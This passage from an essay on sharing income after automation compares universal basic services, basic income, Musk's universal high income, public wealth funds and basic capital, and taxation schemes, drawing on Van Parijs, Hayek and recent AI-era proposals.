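One objection is that people cannot leave a bad public service as they can a bad shop. Gough replies that choice is worth little when people cannot judge what they are buying, and that decades of competition in British public services have largely failed to improve results. Coote and Percy would allow several kinds of provider and give users a say in planning. But attending planning meetings takes time and confidence, and people who lack both may get a worse service. Better-off users could still pay for alternatives, such as a taxi instead of a free bus.

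Supporters accept that services cannot meet every need. Coote (2021), in *Towards a Sustainable Welfare State*, treats cash and services as two parts of one social wage and would add an income guarantee. Portes and colleagues had earlier modelled a taxable payment of £20 a week to everyone. It would have cost a net £44.5bn, more than all four services, even after replacing child benefit and reducing pensions and other payments. The poorest three-tenths of households would have been only £3 to £5 a week better off. Such a small gain for the cost suggests that a small universal payment is a bad way to fill the gaps that services leave.

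### Free services when wages fail

The main texts on UBS treat automation as one pressure among several. In the 2017 report, Portes expected technology to keep low-paid work insecure and to send most of the gains to people with scarce skills and owners of successful firms. The report estimated that people who used every service could take a pay cut of up to 30% and be no worse off. The services would therefore cushion falling wages, but most people who lost all their wages would still need an income.

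Portes also worried that the state would come to depend on taxing a few high earners, who might resist or avoid the tax. The 2017 plan would raise about £45bn by cutting the tax-free allowance from £11,500 to £4,300. The poorest tenth of households would gain 30% on average and the top seven-tenths would lose 2%. Much of the £45bn would come from wages, so under high automation a government would have to tax profits or property instead, or own some of the machines.

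Jacob applies the idea directly to AI. People who lost their jobs would keep their health care, transport and homes, but a few owners would still control the machines, and the services would always depend on taxing them. Jacob therefore also wants workers to own more of the economy. The think tank Autonomy makes a different case in *Universal Basic Services* (2025), which blames privatisation and underinvestment for Britain's unmet needs and calls for "a shared infrastructure of public abundance". Its subtitle, *Building public luxury*, departs from the old idea that the state supplies necessities and the market everything else.

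Some governments have extended free provision, most clearly in child care. Since September 2025 the British government has funded 30 hours of child care a week in term time for children in England from the age of nine months, but only if their parents work. A parent whose job disappeared would lose most of that help, so the scheme would fail many families under high automation. New Mexico announced that it would offer free child care to families at every income level from November 2025. The state pays for much of its early-years spending from funds built up from oil and gas revenue, so the programme depends less on taxing wages.

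## A cash income large enough for necessities

A universal basic income (UBI) would let each person decide what to treat as a necessity. Popper-Lynkeus's ministry would have delivered food by the kilogram, and the 2017 plan for universal basic services would have provided bus passes. Under a UBI, the government sends money, which people can spend on bread or travel as they choose. The government still has to choose an amount, and most supporters start from the cost of necessities, so the distinction between necessities and luxuries still affects the size of the payment.

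The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has argued for the idea since the 1980s, often with the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght. *Basic income*, a chapter drawn from their 2017 book, describes the payment as unconditional because it goes to each individual, at a rate that does not depend on who else lives in the home, with no means test or work requirement. People could therefore take a job or turn down a bad one without losing the payment.

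Governments that give goods or vouchers instead of money usually want to stop people wasting the help on what Van Parijs and Vanderborght call "luxuries or worse". The two reply that sending cash takes fewer officials than distributing food or housing and leaves less room for favouritism. Their main reason for preferring cash is freedom, since even people on small budgets have preferences of their own. They make exceptions for schooling and basic health insurance, partly because everyone gains from living among healthy and educated people. They would also forbid people to mortgage the payment, much as the Goodmans would have forbidden people to sell their certificates.

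### Full and partial payments

*Basic Income*, an anthology of research (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), calls a basic income full if it is large enough to meet a person's basic needs and partial if it is smaller. Writers disagree about whether a partial payment counts as a basic income. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020) holds that a payment too small for basic needs only tops up some other income. Van Parijs, in a Boston Review essay (2000), explains that the payment is "basic" because people can build on it with any other income, and that it may fall short of a decent living or exceed one.

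The proposals that he and Vanderborght consider realistic are for partial payments. They cite economists who suggest about €600 a month for adults in Belgium and €500 in France, both below the official poverty line. Existing benefits would make up the difference. Someone who now gets €1,000 a month in means-tested help would receive €600 with no conditions and the other €400 under the old rules. A partial payment therefore simplifies little, because officials would still have to apply the old rules.

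Whether a UBI is partial or full matters a great deal under high automation. Someone with a part-time job can live on a partial payment plus wages, but someone with no prospect of wages needs the full amount or must rely on the conditional benefits that UBI was meant to improve on.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment multiplied by the number of people who get it. The net cost is the amount transferred from some people to others, or the gross cost minus what people pay back in their own taxes.

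Suppose a country has three single-person households and pays each 6,000 a year, funded by a flat tax of one-third on all other income. Widerquist and colleagues use the same payment and tax rate in their illustration.

| Household | Income before | Tax | Payment | Income after | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | +6,000 |
| B | 12,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | +2,000 |
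| C | 42,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 | −8,000 |
| Total | 54,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | 0 |

The gross cost is 18,000, a third of the country's income. The net cost is only 8,000, which C pays for A and B. The remaining 10,000 is tax that B and C get back in their own payments, 4,000 for B and 6,000 for C.

A household breaks even when its tax equals its payment, which happens when its income equals the payment divided by the tax rate. Here that is 6,000 ÷ ⅓, or 18,000, which is also the average income of the three households. The break-even income always equals the average income when a flat tax exactly covers the payments, because the required tax rate is the payment divided by average income. Most people in rich countries have less than the average income, so most would gain under a scheme like this.

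Karl Widerquist, one of the anthology's editors, told Georgetown University that the net cost of the UBI he had modelled for the United States was more than 84% below the gross cost. Based on 2024 data, paying $16,000 to every adult and $8,000 to every child would have a gross cost of $4.86 trillion and a net cost of about $780 billion, assuming a 50% tax on the other income of people who gain overall.

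Critics who quote only the gross cost therefore mislead people, but the net cost leaves out the tax rate, which affects how much people choose to work. In the example, B keeps only two-thirds of any extra earnings. The organisers of Switzerland's 2016 referendum on basic income suggested a payment of 39% of GDP per head, which would need a flat tax of roughly 39% to fund the payment alone. Replacing existing benefits would lower that rate, but taxable income is smaller than GDP, which would raise it. Trials cannot show how many people would stop working, because participants know that the money will end.

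A means-tested benefit that topped everyone up to 6,000 would cost much less, since only A would get anything. But it would fall by the full amount a person earned, so someone who found a job paying 4,000 would still have 6,000 in total. With the basic income, that person would have about 8,670. Many people also fail to claim means-tested help. Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite a French official estimate that only about half of those entitled to France's main minimum income received it.

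Under the negative income tax, which the American economist Milton Friedman championed, the government calculates each household's tax, subtracts the guaranteed sum, and pays the household the difference if the result is negative. A would receive 6,000, B would receive 2,000, and C would pay 8,000. Everyone ends up with the same income as under the basic income, but the government's budget shows 8,000 of spending instead of 18,000. Van Parijs, in *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, a response to his critics in *Boston Review*, calls the apparent saving "fiscal cosmetics". He prefers to pay everyone in advance, so that people who lose a job already have the money and don't have to wait for a tax office to work out what they are owed.

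Now suppose a machine that C owns takes over B's job, and C collects the 12,000 that B used to earn. The country's income is still 54,000 and a tax of one-third still covers the payments, but C now pays all of it, and the net cost rises from 8,000 to 12,000. B's income after tax falls from 14,000 to 6,000. If the machines also doubled total income, a tax of one-sixth would cover the payments. High automation could therefore make a basic income easier to afford, but the tax might be harder to collect because it would have to come from fewer people.

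### The argument from real freedom

Van Parijs's main argument for UBI concerns justice. People are formally free if nobody forces them to do things and the law protects their rights. To be really free, they also need the means to do what they might want to do. A cleaner may legally quit at any time, but she cannot afford to if her rent is due on Friday. Van Parijs wants a society to give as much real freedom as possible to the people who have least of it. His 1995 book *Real Freedom for All* defines real freedom as the freedom to choose "among the various lives one might wish to lead", not just among things to buy (quoted in *Justifying Basic Income*, 1996).

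It is hard to explain why people who work should pay for people who prefer not to. Philippe Van Parijs's 1991 article *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, which Widerquist and colleagues reprint, describes two equally talented people. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy wants an easy life. Each starts with an equal plot of land. Crazy would like to farm both plots, and Lazy would happily give his up for a share of the crop. If a plot is worth 1,000 a year, Crazy owes 2,000 for using both and gets 1,000 back as her own grant, while Lazy gets 1,000 for giving up his plot. On this account, Lazy receives the value of his share of land that neither of them made, so he is not living off Crazy's work.

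Taxing land and inheritances would not pay for much. Van Parijs estimated that everything people inherit or receive as gifts amounts to 10 to 15% of national income in societies like his own, and taxing it would shrink it. He therefore counted jobs as assets too. Economists have explained why firms pay their staff more than equally able unemployed people would accept. Replacing workers is expensive, and workers who have a good wage to lose tend to shirk less. A good job is then a scarce asset, like land, and he calls the extra pay an employment rent. Auctioning every job would be impractical, so he would tax wages instead and share out the proceeds. This argument justifies a much larger payment, close to the highest that a country could sustain.

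### The surfers of Malibu

The best-known objection comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who suggested counting leisure as one of the goods that a just society distributes. On this account, people who surf all day off Malibu already have a large share of leisure, so they "must find a way to support themselves" and have no claim on public funds. The objection reflects the common belief that it is unfair for people who can work to live off the labour of others.

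Van Parijs argues that surfers live on their share, or less than their share, of rents that people with good jobs would otherwise keep. He says they would still have to do some work if they wanted "fancy surfboards" or a Malibu mansion. A payment at that level would amount to a cash version of an arrangement in which people work for luxuries. *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?* (Van Parijs and Vanderborght 2019) describes a similar utopia, in which the state covers basic needs and earnings are only "pocket money".

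This reply works if everybody starts with an equal claim to land and jobs, even people who do not want to use them, but many people do not accept that premise. Lazy never wanted to farm, and Crazy would have been better off if Lazy had not been there to claim half the land. The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar has argued for many years that such an income exploits those who work, and he still disputes Van Parijs's denial.

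In a 2001 essay in the same anthology, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes social insurance as a contract in which people earn a right to support by being willing to support others when they can. She argues that a payment that lets healthy adults be idle would undermine this contract. She also objects that equal cash gives unequal freedom, since a disabled person needs more money than a healthy one to get around. Van Parijs would keep extra help for disabled people, which answers her second objection.

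Van Parijs argues in *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* that people are entitled to some transfers just because they belong to a community, regardless of their contribution or need. He and Vanderborght later accepted reciprocity within joint projects, such as cooking a family meal or keeping a city clean, but not in distributing basic entitlements. They admit that the boundary between the two needs more work, and it does, because a national economy looks much like a joint project.

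High automation would weaken the surfer objection considerably. If machines caught the fish and built the houses, a surfer who lived off their output would take very little of anyone's labour. But automation would also weaken the 1991 reply, because employment rents shrink as jobs disappear. Van Parijs and Vanderborght's 2019 version of the reply suits an automated economy better. They argue that most income in rich countries consists of gifts, largely from earlier generations, which no living person created and which are "up for fair distribution among all".

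### Who deserves what the machines produce

Nieswandt's argument from merit responds to a simpler and more usual case for basic income under automation, which is that machines will make most workers superfluous, these workers will need support, and the government should therefore pay everyone out of the gains. She points out that this case bases the payment on need and leaves in place the assumption that the owners of the machines are entitled to all the income from them, which makes the payment a form of charity.

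She observes that most people judge unearned incomes by where they come from. A shareholder and a benefit claimant both live off other people's work, but the public tends to regard the dividend as deserved and the benefit as a donation. A basic income justified by need would leave former workers in the claimant's position. One future she describes has a class of superfluous people who survive on "scraps from the table". She argues that this case for UBI takes the owners' claim to the gains from automation for granted, though she does not try to prove that claim wrong. If a factory buys a robot and each worker turns out twice as many shoes, it is not obvious that the whole gain belongs to the person who paid for the robot.

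The objection does not apply to Van Parijs, who never relied on need. For him the payment is each person's share of a common inheritance, so recipients are as entitled to it as shareholders are to dividends. Anderson noticed that this could matter politically. She wrote that Americans do not resent Alaska's yearly payment to residents from oil revenue, because they connect it with owning property.

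Nieswandt also doubts that automation will end most work, since firms in competitive markets have tended to use better machines to make more goods. The record so far supports her. But she relied partly on the view, common among researchers in 2020, that AI would remain limited to narrow and repetitive tasks. That view has proved wrong, as by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

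### Basic income as a response to AI

Heads of the companies building these systems have also taken up the idea. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Axios covered on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argues that AI may replace human thinking more generally than earlier technologies replaced other skills. Growth would then be easy but sharing it would be hard. He would begin with better statistics and measures to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he thinks governments would probably need to give long-term income support to "a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggests doing this through accounts that give everyone some capital, or through a universal basic income funded by taxes on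 "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets).

Amodei gives no amount for the payment and no tax rate, so nobody can yet tell whether it would cover necessities. It would also not be universal if it went to only part of the labour force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals that accompanied the essay, is more cautious still. It plans for three levels of unemployment, 5%, 10% and "unprecedented", and lists basic income only under the last, as something new taxes "might" pay for.

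Taxing profits and capital gains fits the problem, since both should grow as machines take over the work and revenue from taxes on wages falls. But capital gains tax is usually due only when the owner sells, so people who keep their shares can put it off for years.

Other AI leaders want more than a basic payment. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Elon Musk's forecast of a "universal high income" and reports that Sam Altman now prefers giving people a stake in AI itself. Long-standing supporters of basic income are wary of some of these AI leaders. Van Parijs and Vanderborght wrote in 2019 that their case did not depend on robots abruptly putting tens of millions out of work. They thought the split that technical change was creating between high and low earnings was reason enough for a basic income.

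### A subsistence payment and the ownership of machines

Some critics on the left are suspicious of the employers' enthusiasm. In *Beyond Redistribution*, the Harvard legal researcher Ava Liu accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. But she objects that it comes too late, after executives have decided what to automate and kept the technology, the data and the profits, leaving the state to support the people they no longer employ. Firms may even automate more aggressively if they know the state will support those people. She would rather give workers a say through unions and employee ownership, and change the data and intellectual property laws that help to concentrate wealth.

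In il manifesto's interview *Philippe Van Parijs*, Van Parijs answers a related charge, that basic income is a free-market utopia. He cites a former Italian minister who said that Italians with a basic income would lie in the sun eating pasta. The minister's cleaner, he says, might use even a modest payment to cut her hours and collect her children earlier, and the minister would have to pay more to keep her. The payment thus gives power to people who own nothing. He and Vanderborght also agree with their critics that governments must curb capital's share of income, because a generous payment would otherwise be unaffordable, and they welcome stronger unions as a way to do this.

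The cleaner's example is persuasive for an economy that needs cleaners. Her power comes from being able to refuse, and she loses it if the minister can buy a machine that cleans. Under high automation, people living on a basic income would have their votes but little bargaining power at work, and Gorz's worry that society can withdraw tomorrow what it grants today would fully apply to them. Liu's criticism gets stronger on this point as automation advances.

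This criticism applies more to subsistence payments than to Van Parijs's theory. He wants the highest payment that a country can sustain, which ought to be more than enough for necessities. If machines made a country several times richer, a government that paid everyone only enough for food and rent and left the rest to the machines' owners would fall well short of what he thinks justice requires.

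## A high income or a share of capital for everyone

Van Parijs wanted the highest payment a country could sustain. If machines made the country rich enough, that payment would cover far more than necessities, and nobody would need to list them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, would provide such an income by sending everyone large cheques. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would give everyone a share in the machines, and the British writer Aaron Bastani would take the machines into common ownership.

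### Elon Musk's universal high income

In April 2026 Musk posted on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He did not specify an amount or a tax in the post. He added that prices would not rise, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods much more than the government increased the money supply.

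The reasoning about prices is sound up to a point. If output and the money stock both grow by 20% in a year, prices can stay roughly the same. If the money stock equals 70% of a year's output, the government could then create and hand out new money worth 14% of output. At 3% growth, it could hand out only about 2%. So new money could pay for a high income only during an extraordinary boom, and only if the supply of goods kept pace with the payments. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

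Musk went further in September 2026, telling China Media Group that money might not matter at all in future and that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. He expects a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, points out that Musk has made similar predictions for years and kept pushing back the date.

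Later that month Musk said at the White House that robots and superintelligence would let everyone in the world have better medical care than anyone present, himself included. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter said. Musk replied that jobs had always changed. Stanciuc (2026) discusses the exchange in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets*, noting that the United States spent $14,775 a head on health care in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable countries, yet 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any time in 2025. A country can produce plenty of something and still leave people without it. A large enough payment to everyone would solve that, but Musk has not said how large the payment he proposes would be.

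### Sam Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman was for years the technology industry's best-known supporter of basic income, and he helped fund a large American trial of it. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that on 30 April 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in it as strongly. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted by the blogger nicolleweeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

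In 2024, Altman suggested a "universal basic compute" that could give everybody a slice of the compute, or processing power, used to run GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported that people could use their slice, sell it or donate it to cancer research. Most people would probably sell, so they would receive a cash payment that depended on the price of compute. That price tends to fall as chips improve, and a claim on one model loses value when a better model replaces it. The slice would also carry no vote in the company. nicolleweeks objects that private schemes of this kind could make people depend on a corporation instead of on their rights as citizens.

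Giving people equities is a more familiar idea. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and OpenAI's paper warns that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to an American fund.

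Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His bill of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. The threshold would be $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block harmful decisions. At June's valuations the fund would hold $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

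The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but either plan would pay little at today's valuations. A 5% stake in the same companies would yield about $100 per person. Few technology companies pay out close to 5% of their value each year, so the fund would have to sell shares to maintain the dividend. Sanders's office expects the payments to grow with the companies and says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But the public would own half the shares, so a crash would cut its dividend too.

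The idea has support outside the left. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President J. D. Vance said President Trump also favoured giving Americans a stake in AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a government that relies on AI dividends for part of its revenue has a reason to go easy on AI companies.

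### Aaron Bastani's luxury communism

Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, published *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* in 2019. He argues that solar power, robots, gene editing, cultured meat and eventually asteroid mining will push the cost of producing one more unit of energy, labour, medicine, food and minerals towards zero. Copies of music and software already cost almost nothing to make. Firms that sell such goods for profit have to keep them scarce through patents, copyright or monopoly, so he concludes that abundance will reach everyone only if the public owns the technology. He thinks ordinary people could then live much as billionaires do now, if they wanted to.

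To get there, he proposes free public services in health, education, housing, transport and information, along with worker-owned firms and public investment banks. He prefers this to a basic income. Although he promises luxury for everybody, his programme begins with necessities, largely the same ones as in the 2017 plan for universal basic services. His forecast of costs is much weaker for physical goods than for digital ones. A house needs land and materials even if the labour to build it is cheap, and nobody has yet mined asteroids commercially to supply more materials.

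### Who controls the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI compare proposals for sharing income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots able to do people's jobs. They assume that the state has already decided how much to raise, and ask how each proposal would distribute it. They rank the proposals by how much control people would get over the machines that generate the income.

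| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Votes for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state can also vote as a shareholder, wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
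| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment of their own | They can direct it, shut it down or destroy it |

Universal high income has no row of its own because Trammell and Ho regard it as a basic income in an economy whose output is exploding. Universal basic services do not fit on the scale either. Trammell and Ho call them the exception in a debate that rarely considers restricting transfers to a "whitelist of necessities". Most proposals from the AI industry indeed do not consider such a restriction. But people tend to name necessities again when they discuss what the money is for. Sanders's office, for example, hopes that the fund will eventually secure health care, education and housing for all.

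Control matters to Trammell and Ho because a payment lasts only as long as somebody is willing to make it, and workers whom nobody needs cannot defend it by striking. Kill switches could let people stop machines much as strikers stop work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if governments did it badly, and they offer it mainly to show how far control could go. They also give the opposite case, that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly, and that this could continue.

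They acknowledge that the ranking may not always hold. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small shareholders would have, and some shares carry no votes.

Even if control is valuable, the state need not supply it. People could use a cash income to buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or they could trust in the next payment and buy nothing. Trammell and Ho compare the choice with the one between cash and food stamps, and give three reasons for providing capital in kind:

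- **Bad choices.** People who are used to living by their work, and to trusting the state, might save too little or invest badly.
- **Effects on others.** Concentrated ownership could give a few people undue power, especially if they commanded autonomous drones that could reproduce themselves.
- **Scale.** A state fund could buy into private firms that are closed to small investors, cast votes for everyone, and install kill switches more cheaply than individuals could.

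They do not say which side has the better case. The reason about effects on others seems the strongest. One person's few shares make no difference to how concentrated ownership is, so even someone who fears concentration has little reason to buy them. The same point also favours a fund over individual shareholdings, because a small shareholder has equally little reason to study a company and vote.

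### Taxes when wages are a small part of income

All these schemes need money, and governments now raise most of theirs from wages and consumer spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine what happens to those sources as machines take over. A tax on wages has a ceiling, because higher rates lead people to work less. In their model the ceiling is

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

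where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Take ε as 0.5. With capital receiving a third of income, roughly as it does now, a wage tax could raise at most 50% of output. If capital received 90%, the most it could raise would be about 9.5% of output, and that would require a tax rate of 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely first on taxing consumption. The tax applies to all spending, whether people pay for it from wages, profits or inherited wealth. A constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. A 100% tax takes half of what shoppers pay, and a 900% tax takes nine-tenths. If the government shared out the revenue equally, living standards would converge as the rate rose. In their model without wages, the tax could approach complete equality without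 reducing output. Real governments would have to stop at a much lower rate, because people would evade the tax or make more things at home.

A consumption tax would pay for a universal high income for as long as the owners of machines spent what they earned. An owner who earns 1,000 and spends 10, tax included, pays less than 10 in consumption tax however high the rate. If AI firms reinvested nearly everything, most of the economy would escape the tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends consumption taxes for the transition but warns that they may fail under full automation.

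For that later stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly. They compare the capital to a growing tree, where harvesting too much leaves less for later and harvesting too little means people go without now. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to about 11% if people are less willing to shift consumption over time and capital yields 20% a year.

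A fund that already owns part of the capital needs no such tax on its own share. Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up public holdings before wages collapse, because the holdings gain the most value when wage taxes fail. Acquiring them is difficult. Governments can buy shares with ordinary tax revenue, accept gifts such as Altman's 5%, or tax companies in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz suggest this last method for generative AI firms. Korinek and Lockwood note that a one-time levy on existing capital does not distort saving if nobody sees it coming, but owners will call it expropriation, and investors who have seen one levy may expect another. Sanders's 50% tax faces this objection.

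For universal basic capital, the state would need the same shares and would then give them to individuals. For universal basic compute, the government would have to buy compute or require companies to supply it, which amounts to a tax in kind. Under Bastani's common ownership, the surplus would belong to the public without a tax, but the public would first have to acquire the firms.

### Alaska, Norway and a worked example

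Two existing funds show how the dividends might work. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, which was $1,000 in 2025. Norway saves its oil and gas revenue in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $360,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, nearly $11,000 a head, through the state budget, so Trammell and Ho place the fund closer to universal basic services. Both governments already had rights over the oil, an advantage that an AI fund would lack. Sanders argues that the public has a similar claim on AI because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity".

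If such a fund pays out everything it earns, the yearly payout per person is the fund's share of the country's capital, times capital's share of income, times output per head. For a fund that continues to own 10% of all capital, a tenfold rise in output per head would therefore raise the payout tenfold if capital's share of income stayed the same.

| | Before | After, capital share unchanged | After, capital share of 90% |
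|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 60,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Capital's share of income | one-third | one-third | 90% |
| Capital income per head | 20,000 | 200,000 | 540,000 |
| Fund's payout per head | 2,000 | 20,000 | 54,000 |

In the last column, someone with no wages would receive almost as much as the average income before automation. This is the best argument for a share of capital over a fixed payment, because the payout rises with both output and capital's share of it, without anyone having to vote for an increase.

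The result depends on the fund keeping its 10% of the capital. If output grew because private owners reinvested their profits and the capital stock grew tenfold, a fund that paid out all its income would own about 1% of the capital, and the payout would be 5,400. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest too, and pay people less in the meantime. The table also leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which must come out of capital income.

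### Castles without hills

Economic growth cannot increase the supply of positional goods, such as the home with the best view. Robots might build everyone a castle, but they could not give everyone a hilltop site above the same bay. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* jokes that everyone will live in a penthouse under Musk's plan, but a tower has only one top floor.

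If the payout is 54,000, as before, and a tenth of the people own all the capital outside the fund, each of them has about 4.9 million a year, some ninety times what the rest receive. In the town of a hundred people with ten flats overlooking its only park, the ten capital owners can have all ten flats, and further growth alone would not change that. If the fund owned all the capital, each person would have 540,000 and the flats would go to the people who cared most about the view. Spreading ownership can change who gets positional goods such as these flats, but it does not increase their number.

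Altman conceded part of this in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he expected most goods to become much cheaper but thought luxury goods and land might become much more expensive. Since homes need land, the problem could also affect necessities such as housing.

Musk and Bastani answer, in effect, by comparing people with today's rich rather than with their future neighbours. This works well for medicine but badly for the flats. A cure is worth as much to a patient when everyone else can have it, and better treatment than a billionaire gets in 2026 would be an enormous gain even for someone at the bottom of the income scale. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) adds that people will find new things to want, which is likely, but some of those will be positional, like the flats.

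Korinek and Lockwood's work suggests a better reply, which is to tax the rent on land in a good position. The supply of such land is fixed, so the tax does not reduce it, and the government can share the proceeds. The ten people with a view would then pay the other ninety for it. Under Bastani's common ownership, people could instead share the flats themselves, with a rota giving each of the hundred about five weeks a year overlooking the park. Somebody would have to write the rules and decide which other goods were scarce enough to need them.

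## Wages, prices and limited assistance instead of a guarantee

The proposals so far promise everyone something, whether food, bus passes, cash or shares. Some economists would make no such promise, because they think wages and falling prices supply most people with necessities better than a government could. The Austrian economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises wanted the state to help only people in need. The contemporary economists Daron Acemoglu and Pavlina Tcherneva want the government to do much more, but they also rely on wages. Acemoglu would steer technology towards uses that raise demand for labour, and Tcherneva would have the state offer a paid job to anyone who wants one.

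### Luxuries as trials

Hayek argued that ordinary goods usually begin as luxuries. In *The Common Sense of Progress* (1960), a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, he wrote that fairly poor people in the United States and western Europe could by then afford a car, a refrigerator or a flight because richer people had bought these things while they were still expensive. He saw this early spending, which can look like waste, as "payment for the experimentation with a style of living" that many people would later share. He thought many goods would never become available if no one could have them until everyone could.

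He added that a planned economy would face the same problem, because officials would have to choose people to try new goods before the rest. New goods make sense only as parts of a whole way of life, so officials would need an entire class of such people. Inequality would be about as large as in a market economy, but officials would decide who got ahead and which goods were worth trying.

This is a good argument against equal incomes and a weaker one against guaranteed necessities. Popper-Lynkeus and the Goodmans both kept a free market in luxuries, so rich people could go on trying new things. Hayek's remaining objection is that taking from the rich helps the poor to catch up for a while but slows everyone down in the long run. His evidence was that Britain and Scandinavia had stagnated since the war while West Germany, Belgium and Italy had grown fast. But he described the fast growers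 as "impoverished" and argued in the same chapter that those who follow can move faster than those who lead. Catching up could therefore explain the difference even if welfare spending did no harm.

High automation might also stop luxuries from spreading beyond the rich. Hayek saw no harm in large fortunes as long as incomes formed a fairly continuous scale, but he accepted that great gaps in it might be a reason for concern. In the earlier example of a public fund that owns a tenth of the capital, each person in the richest tenth had about ninety times the income of anyone else, with nobody in between. Hayek also expected firms to turn from the rich to the mass market once ordinary people had more to spend. If most people had no income, firms would have no reason to do so, however cheaply they could make the goods.

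He admitted that some luxuries, such as personal services, never spread, since not everyone can have a servant. He thought progress took these services away even from the wealthy. Capable machines might let them spread, because a robot could cook for a household without taking up another person's day. Machines would not make positional goods, such as the flats overlooking the park, any less scarce.

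### Relief for people in want

In later chapters of *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek thought a free society could protect everyone against severe deprivation, but could not promise people the standard of living that somebody believes they deserve. He took for granted a system of public relief that gives the same minimum to everyone who can prove need, so that nobody lacks food or shelter. He expected this minimum to rise as a country grew richer.

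Hayek would also let the state compel people to insure against old age, sickness and unemployment, much as it compels drivers to insure against injuring others, because people who failed to insure would become a charge on the public. He opposed a state monopoly that ran the insurance itself and paid "adequate" pensions to everyone over a certain age. He expected politicians to compete for votes by raising such pensions, even for people who were not poor and had not paid for them.

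Hayek's case against a free health service conflicts with Gough's claim that needs can be fully met. He argued that doctors can almost always do something more for a patient, so somebody has to decide when to stop, and he wanted patients to be able to pay for further care. He accepted that a free system might cure workers quickly while neglecting some of "the aged and mortally ill", and thought this was probably in everyone's interest. Putting workers first is harsh in any economy, and under high automation it would also lose its justification, because few patients of any age would have jobs to return to.

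Mises allowed less. In *Socialism* (published in German in 1922), he discussed the "right to existence", one of three economic rights that the Austrian jurist Anton Menger had identified in socialist thought. Mises thought this right harmless if it meant subsistence for people who have no means, cannot work and have no relatives to support them, and he noted that most communities had provided this for centuries. But socialists meant that everyone could claim the necessities of life before society met anybody's less urgent wants. Mises replied that nobody can say exactly what existence requires or compare the urgency of different people's needs. He concluded that the claim would become a demand for equal shares of everything, which only state ownership of production could deliver.

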